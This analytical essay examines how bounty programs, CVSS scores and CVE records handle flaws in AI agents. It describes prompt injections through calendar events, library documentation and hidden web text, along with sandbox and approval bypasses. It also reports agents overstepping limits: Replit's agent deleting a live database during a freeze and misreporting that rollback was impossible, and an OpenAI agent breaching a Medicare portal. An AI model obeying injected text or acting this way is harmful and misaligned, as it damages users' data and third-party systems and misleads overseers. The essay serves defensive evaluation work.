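Claude Desktop Extensions are add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop app to other services and to the computer itself. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, they run without a sandbox and with full privileges on the machine. LayerX tested a situation much like the invented home assistant example. The user had given Claude access to a Google calendar and to a tool that runs commands, then asked it to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained plainly worded instructions to download and run some code, and Claude followed them without asking for confirmation.

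Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, telling LayerX that the flaw fell outside its "current threat model" because users choose which tools to install and what those tools may do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that the victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic did not dispute the facts, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026). The debate was about whether vendors are responsible for shipping secure products or customers are responsible for adjusting the settings.

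LayerX rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum CVSS score. The rating assumes that the victim does nothing, although the user did ask Claude to look at the calendar. Counting that request as an action makes little difference under version 3.1:

- (6.048 + 2.835) × 1.08 = 9.594, which gives 9.6 (Critical)

A CVSS score can't settle this disagreement because it measures how severe a flaw is, whereas Anthropic's position was that the user had accepted the risk.

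Anthropic reasonably argues that people who install a tool for running commands and then turn off its prompts know that commands will run without their seeing them. LayerX answers that these users never agreed to let a calendar event choose the commands. Approving each tool separately is different from approving every way of combining them. A user with ten tools has made ten decisions, but the output of any one tool can influence how the agent uses the other nine. That makes 90 pairs, and few users will have considered the pair used in an attack.

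Anthropic's comparison with other third-party software is also weaker than it looks, because an ordinary program does roughly what its developer wrote, while a command tool controlled by a model may act on any text the model reads.

LayerX argues that calendar data should never pass to a tool that runs code unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. One request might stop the first malicious event, but if the permission lasted, the next one would get through. Asking every time would bring back the prompts that people approve by habit.

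No public Anthropic rule from February 2026 covered the case. Anthropic's May 2026 policy supports its reply by analogy, since it holds people who turn on auto-accept-edits in Claude Code responsible for what follows. GitHub might also call the result the user's own decision, because the user had switched off the usual confirmation. OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules would give LayerX more support. OpenAI's examples of qualifying reports include an agent that uses a tool without the user's proper understanding or confirmation, and Microsoft rates a privileged action that needs no click as Critical. On balance, the rules differ more because of how each company thinks about consent than because of how much harm the attack does.

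Anthropic does accept that failing to ask for a user's confirmation can be a vulnerability. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder before it acts on certain files there. A record published in the GCVE vulnerability database on 5 May 2026 describes a flaw that let a malicious project skip this question and run commands immediately. The user still had to copy the project and start Claude Code in it, and the attacker had to know or guess the location of a folder that the user already trusted. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84. The case was easy to classify despite those obstacles because the user had never confirmed that they trusted the malicious project.

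A 2026 brief from the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, describes a harder case. When its researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review the security of an outside software library, text in the library's documentation led both agents to run a malicious program. The attack did not require the user to say yes to the folder-trust question, because the text was in ordinary documentation rather than a settings file. The researchers had chosen modes in which an AI classifier approves commands that seem safe and refers the rest to a person.

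Anyone who chooses a mode in which software approves an agent's actions accepts some risk of error. But Anthropic and OpenAI advertise these modes as safer than letting an agent run everything, so a user may reasonably expect them to catch an attack. GitHub's principle that an outcome follows from the user's decision doesn't fit the AI Now test well, because it concerns a user who has seen a description of the change and accepted it. In that test, software made the decision and nobody saw a description.

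The two sides sometimes disagree even about whether the product asked for permission. SquareX, another browser security firm, claimed that an extension built into Comet could run commands on the user's computer without consent. It said it reported this to Perplexity on 4 November 2025 and had received no response by the time it published. Perplexity replied in SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* that users must agree to install local MCP servers and then confirm each command. SquareX answered that its researchers never saw a request for permission.

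Perplexity called SquareX's work "fake security research" but added protections anyway. It also said that it could not open SquareX's report and that SquareX had ignored its requests for access. It had said much the same about LayerX.

Most programs would probably side with Perplexity on eligibility. An attacker would first have to take over Perplexity's site or the extension, and SquareX's demonstration relied on manually loading a fake extension. Microsoft's exclusion for extensive or unlikely user actions would probably apply. SquareX argued that it meant to show how much power the extension had, and that other ways of reaching it would require less from the user. That may be a good reason to redesign the extension, but it falls short of demonstrating a practical attack. A third party should have been able to check the disagreement about the permission request easily by running the browser,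 but SecurityWeek reported only the two companies' statements.

### A known weakness in a new product

GitHub at first closed Guan's Copilot report partly because it already knew about the limitation he had used. Any company that builds on a language model could give a similar reply. The Decoder's coverage of the Desktop Extensions attack cites Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro, who traces the attack to the models' well-known inability to tell content from instructions. Each hijacked agent could therefore be seen as another example of the same flaw in the underlying model.

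If a company took this view consistently, it would have no reason to pay for a second hijack, because its engineers would learn nothing new about the cause and could not fix it anyway.

The harm depends on the product. A company that connects a home assistant to a lock can reduce the danger without fixing the model, for example by requiring confirmation or preventing calendar text from triggering the lock. These are decisions about a particular product, and a report can show that one of them was wrong.

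Microsoft, Google and OpenAI mostly agree with the researchers in their published rules, because they accept reports of injections that harm someone other than the attacker. The main exceptions are classes of flaw for which a company is already preparing a general fix.

A researcher still has to show an effect that those rules recognize, as ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) illustrates. ActiveFence, an AI security firm, hid text in a web page and later in a shared document. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the assistant displayed a false notice about upgrading, with a link to a payment page that ActiveFence controlled. ActiveFence reported this to Perplexity on 16 September 2025, and Perplexity marked it "non-applicable" nine days later.

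ActiveFence published its findings on 6 October. On 9 October, Perplexity raised the severity and changed the classification to "Markdown/HTML Injection", which means that an attacker can insert formatting or links into what the user sees. ActiveFence then took the post down for four days so Perplexity could fix the flaw.

The order of events suggests that publication led Perplexity to change its mind, though it might have reconsidered anyway. Perplexity reclassified the report under a conventional web flaw in Comet, which it could fix without making the model immune to hidden instructions. The new classification did not address whether prompt injection is a known weakness.

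Other programs' rules only partly support ActiveFence. The assistant showed a misleading message but did nothing in the user's accounts, as in version C of the calendar attack. Google and Microsoft would probably treat that as a content issue. Bugcrowd's taxonomy rates injected formatting P4, which is close to Perplexity's second decision. Perplexity's first decision was defensible under the stricter programs' rules. If a user had entered card details on the false page, the loss would have been real, but the user would have caused it by following the link.

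ActiveFence itself said it is normal for an assistant to display links and summarize everything on a page. It also noted that Comet often recognized the planted text and refused to summarize the page. This protected the user from the false notice, but an attacker could still prevent the user from getting a summary.

Companies were slow to respond to hidden text before agents became common. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and others, who reported that several commercial language systems were vulnerable to a single invisible change in their input. The researchers received little response, and most of the providers did not introduce fixes at the time. This limited response doesn't show whether the companies considered the weakness too general to act on or had nobody responsible for it.

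The AI Now brief concerns the same problem, but its researchers did not test how a program would judge it. They wrote that their attack was outside the scope of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, but they contacted the companies anyway. They report no reply from either company and don't specify which rules exclude the attack.

It is doubtful that AI Now's report would qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty. The bounty covers Codex, and the attack would count as a hijack if it works at least half the time. AI Now says it repeated the attack successfully numerous times but gives no success rate. OpenAI also requires clear steps to fix or reduce the problem, and AI Now believes nobody can remove such flaws at the level of the model. That belief may be the best argument for excluding the report. But OpenAI asks only for a way to reduce the problem, and a restriction on running unfamiliar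 programs might qualify.

Anthropic's rules are harder to apply. The attack involved more than the text the model wrote, so the exclusion of model content shouldn't cover it. It also got a command past Claude Code's approval process, and Anthropic welcomes reports of permission bypasses, though it expects to treat many as duplicates. But here a classifier misjudged the command and approved it, and Anthropic's published clause doesn't address such errors.

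According to the brief, the researchers built the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company could take this as proof that the weakness is shared and not the fault of its own product. But for a user, it means an attacker can prepare one library and use it against customers of two companies.

### CVEs and notices for flaws already fixed

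Guan, who found the attack on the three coding agents, had another dispute with Anthropic in spring 2026. This one was about Claude Code's network sandbox, which lets the agent connect only to approved sites. He found that a specially written address could pass the sandbox's filter as an approved site while the computer connected to a different one. A hijacked agent could have used this to send credentials to an attacker.

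Guan reported the flaw through Anthropic's bounty program, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic said its security team had already found the problem. The company had published the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, before Guan's report arrived on 3 April. Guan says the fix came in version 2.1.90, released in April around the time of his report.

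Anthropic has the better case on the reward because anyone can inspect its evidence, a public code change made a week before Guan's report. If that change fixed the flaw, the version that delivered it to users doesn't matter much for the bounty.

His complaint about the lack of notice is stronger. The flaw was present from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, so users had an unreliable filter for more than five months. Anthropic assigned no CVE and did not mention the repair in its release notes. The code of the fix was public four days before the repaired version shipped, so attackers who watch such repositories had a better chance of learning about the flaw than ordinary users did. This weakens the case for staying quiet to avoid helping attackers.

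ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, issued its own warning, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), on 21 May. It noted that there was no CVE, told users to update immediately and advised them to limit agents' access to sensitive data.

An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a CVE, CVE-2025-66479, but Guan objected to Anthropic attaching it to a software library called sandbox-runtime. Claude Code had treated a setting meant to block all outside connections as permission to allow them all, which Anthropic fixed on 26 November 2025. Guan argued that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library, and that a team relying on the setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off". Scanning software that lists every component of a product could still match the record, but a person searching for known flaws in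 Claude Code might miss it.

Anthropic does publish records for other flaws in Claude Code. An entry in GitLab's advisory database describes CVE-2026-39861, a sandbox escape. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the agent's context. Users with automatic updates had already received the fix, and Anthropic advised everyone else to update. It also thanked the outside researcher who reported the flaw.

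Automatic updates therefore can't be the reason Guan's flaw has no CVE. Perhaps Anthropic publishes CVE records mainly when an outsider reports a flaw first. That would fit these three cases, but users are equally exposed whoever finds the flaw.

The CVE Program's criteria would allow a record for Guan's flaw, because the flaw could expose confidential data, but they don't show that Anthropic had to create one. Microsoft has a more specific policy of publishing a CVE when customers must act to protect themselves. Under that policy, the flaw would have had a record, because Claude Code runs on customers' own computers and those who update manually had to install the new version.

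It is less clear whether a prompt injection should have its own CVE. A useful CVE record names a product, the affected versions and usually the version that fixes the problem. EchoLeak fit that pattern well enough because Microsoft could fix the route by which data left Copilot. In CVE-2026-39861, the injection was only a way to reach an error in the sandbox, which had a definite fix.

No patch fixes agents' general susceptibility to hidden instructions. If every agent had a CVE for it, scanners would flag all of them permanently, and security staff would soon learn to ignore the warning. The counterargument is that staff can hardly track a danger that has no identifier, and that some customers would remove a connection or restrict an agent if they knew the risk.

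The Desktop Extensions attack falls between these cases. It depends on a general weakness, but it also involves named tools and a specific path from a calendar to a program that runs commands. A CVE could not have listed a fixed version, since Anthropic declined to change the product, but it could have identified the combination of tools that administrators should avoid. The more than 10,000 active users LayerX counted might have wanted that warning.

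## Can these tiers grade agents that cause harm without an attacker?

Those disputes all concerned attacks, and most severity tiers are written for attacks. But agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Neither case became public through a bounty program, so we can only infer how Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would have graded them.

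### A deleted database and a breached portal

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's agent during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run unauthorized commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

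A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data by hand.

The OpenAI agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data.

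OpenAI described the breach in an email to Services Australia on 10 September. The agent had found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that its models "took actions we did not intend".

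### Which clauses fit?

The table applies the published rules as if each company had made the agent in question.

| Clause | Replit's deletion | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Google: an attack changes a victim's account or data | Data changed, but there was no attack | The agent added only a test file |
| Google: an attack leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | No leak | Non-public data leaked, though perhaps nothing sensitive |
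| Google: alignment issues are out of scope | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| Microsoft: an attacker takes another user's data or acts on that user's behalf | No attacker and no other user | No attacker except the agent |
| Microsoft: AI-generated content breaks its principles | Covers the false answer at most | Does not fit |
| OpenAI: an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent | Does not fit | Does not fit |
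| OpenAI: an agent repeats a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's website | Does not fit | Wrong website |
| OpenAI: a product performs some other harmful action | Fits, unless an attacker is required | The agent was not a public product |
| OpenAI: a flaw opens a direct path to user harm and has a discrete fix | Fits | The harmed party was not a user |

Google's reward categories all describe attacks, so the Replit case would be ineligible before a panel considered the damage. SecurityWeek also reported that Google excludes alignment issues. Fortune (2026) explains misalignment as an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and deleting a database during a freeze is a clear example. Google's stated reason for the exclusion concerns content problems, and a deleted database is not a content problem. A sympathetic panel might therefore set the exclusion aside, but the case would still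 fit no reward category.

Google's older abuse rules came closer to covering this kind of harm. In the March 2025 copy, Google defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage to a user "when leveraged in an unexpected manner", which describes an agent with a delete command and access to live data fairly well. But the definition also ties abuse risks to weak protection against malicious misuse, and nobody misused Replit's agent.

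Microsoft's AI severity classification defines both graded tiers for prompt injection by what a flaw "allows an attacker to" do to another user. Those tiers don't fit Lemkin's case, in which his own agent deleted his own company's data. The classification recognizes harm without an attacker only where it attributes harmful content to "system malfunctions or malicious use". That part doesn't cover actions and assigns no severity. The agent's false answer about the rollback was content, but Microsoft's category for false information requires an intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding. Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything the document doesn't cover, so it could still grade the deletion, but a researcher could not predict the result.

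OpenAI's rules fit these cases best. Their category for other harmful actions requires plausible and material harm, and a deleted customer database easily meets that standard. However, the program also has a general condition that an attacker could use the flaw. A researcher could meet this condition by showing that a stranger can trigger the same deletion, but the report would then describe a hijack, and the 50% threshold would apply.

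OpenAI's case-by-case clause for unlisted flaws avoids this difficulty because it doesn't mention an attacker. It does require discrete remedies, and Replit's response shows that such remedies existed. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The Medicare case fits worse, even at OpenAI. The company's rule on forbidden actions describes roughly the right behavior but protects only OpenAI's own site. A more basic problem is that bounties depend on outsiders who can try a product, and no outside researcher could have tried this agent because it ran inside an internal evaluation.

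A conventional program could grade the flaw in the portal. OpenAI reported it to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff then validated it, much as a bounty program triages a report. CVSS 3.1 gives two quite different scores, depending on whether the scorer counts what the agent did or what the flaw might have allowed:

- the attacker reads some files and adds one: 2.514 + 3.887 = 6.401, which gives 6.5 (Medium)
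- the attacker can read, change and block everything on the server: 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which gives 9.8 (Critical)

Neither score measures the agent's behavior. The portal's flaw is equally severe whether a person or a model finds it. The agent's behavior is alarming because it exploited a government server during a research task, and it would be just as alarming if the server had held nothing of value.

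### What could a test designer borrow?

A tester chooses the agent's task, tools and data, and can repeat the test as often as the budget allows. For example, a tester could recreate the Replit case. The user would ask the agent to find a bug and declare a freeze, and the agent would have access to a copy of a live database.

Grading by effect is the most useful idea to borrow. The designer compares the database before and after each run and counts any deletion, whatever caused it. Grading by technique, as Bugcrowd did when it rated every prompt injection P1 in 2023, would not work here because there is no attack technique to grade.

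Recording changes and leaks separately also helps. Google's panel pays for the highest category that applies, which is a reasonable way to set a reward but a poor way to record what happened. In the Medicare run, for example, the agent both read files and created one. OpenAI's email is a better model for a test record because it lists what the agent read and wrote, and whether it took credentials, deleted data or kept its access. A designer could turn those items into yes-or-no questions for each run and assign a tier afterwards.

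It is also worth recording whether a person took part. Microsoft lowers the grade when a victim must click, but when there is no attacker, the record should show whether anybody had a real chance to stop the agent. Lemkin had forbidden changes in advance and got no chance to refuse this one. A test should therefore distinguish approval given after an accurate description from approval given to a vague or misleading prompt, and from no approval.

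The requirement for a reproducible demonstration needs the most adjustment. An agent that deletes a live database in one session out of 10,000 would fall below a threshold like OpenAI's, yet a million sessions would produce about 100 deletions. For accidents, a designer should report the rate and the number of runs, and set no minimum rate. The designer should keep the rule's standard of evidence, which is a log and a system state that somebody else can check. A grader who relied on the Replit agent's own account would have recorded a permanent loss, although the data was recoverable.

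### What bounties do not measure

A bounty hunter searches for one input that makes an agent fail. If a malicious invitation succeeds 60% of the time, that rate applies only after someone has found the invitation, and it is weak evidence of how often the agent causes harm in ordinary use. Measuring that requires a sample of the tasks people actually give the agent.

It also requires many runs. If the rebuilt Replit test runs 200 times without a deletion, the true deletion rate could still be about 1.5%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 200 runs roughly one time in twenty. At that rate, agents would delete about 15,000 databases in a million sessions under the same conditions.

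Long tasks make the estimate harder. If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of an unauthorized action, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026. A model that could work for long periods had more opportunities to do things its users had not authorized, and a limited internal rollout revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and added evaluations based on what it had learned.

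Even a well-measured rate may not transfer to another setting. An expert quoted by the science news site Scimex warned that an agent may behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards. The expert was commenting on an agent that had moved through several systems, and argued that testers must judge the whole sequence of actions.

Bounty programs are also poor at counting harm to the agent's own user, because they look for a victim other than the person instructing the agent. In an accident, the user is often the main victim. Lemkin, for example, gave the agent its instructions and lost his own data. A test can count such losses, but its designer has to decide how much responsibility falls on a user who lets an experimental agent near live data. Replit's decision to separate the databases by default suggests that the company accepted much of that responsibility.

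Whether damage can be undone matters as much as the damage itself, but Google's and Microsoft's published tiers for agent attacks don't take this into account. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that reverses database changes as well as code. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, nevertheless recorded "permanent data loss". The entry is dated 19 July, four days before Fortune reported that Lemkin had recovered the data, so a grade based on that summary would have been too high.

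If Lemkin had accepted the agent's false answer about the rollback and given up, the loss could have become permanent in practice. A test should therefore also score, in each run, how much time and work it takes to restore the data and whether the agent described the damage accurately. The Medicare breach shows that restoration can't measure all harm, because Services Australia can delete a test file but cannot undo the agent copying and reading its data.

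Finally, bounty programs can grade only what someone reports. Microsoft pays nothing for Low-severity flaws in Copilot, so researchers have little reason to collect them, and ordinary users may not notice a small unauthorized change. Services Australia did not detect the Medicare breach either, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the agency 29 days later.

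A test designer has the complete logs and can count all such events, including failed attempts. The agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did no known damage, and a bounty program would pay little, if anything, for a report of it. But the attempt shows the same tendency as the breach that followed, and it may have failed only because that server was better protected. Counting attempts would also give a test more events, which makes rates easier to estimate.

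Companies could publish such counts for agents already in use, but they have not agreed on how. After an earlier disclosure that its agents had targeted a German wiki, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", but neither description would lower a grade based on effects.

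### Would two graders agree?

Tiers are useful in a test only if different graders assign the same ones. Piao and colleagues reported a high kappa for sorting policy text, which is not evidence that two people would agree on how severe a deleted database is. There is reason to doubt they would, since a single Claude Code sandbox flaw has published scores of 7.7 and 10.0, and two careful people scoring the Medicare portal could differ by 3.3 points.

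A designer who wants to check agreement should not rely on the percentage of matching grades. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance with the formula κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Suppose two graders each read the logs of 100 runs and each mark 10 as harmful, but only 3 of those are the same runs. They agree on 86 runs out of 100, which sounds good. But they would agree on 82 by luck:

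- *p*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

The graders agree mostly because most runs are harmless, and they barely agree about which runs are harmful. This is likely with any agent that usually behaves well, so the sample for checking agreement should include many more harmful runs than ordinary use would produce. With more than two tiers, weighted kappa can treat a disagreement between Low and Critical as worse than one between High and Critical.

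Graders will probably agree more often on facts than on tiers. They can check whether the database still exists, but rating its loss High or Critical depends on how valuable they think the data was and how likely it was to be backed up. Measuring agreement on facts and on tiers separately would show whether the graders are reading the logs differently or the tier definitions are too vague.
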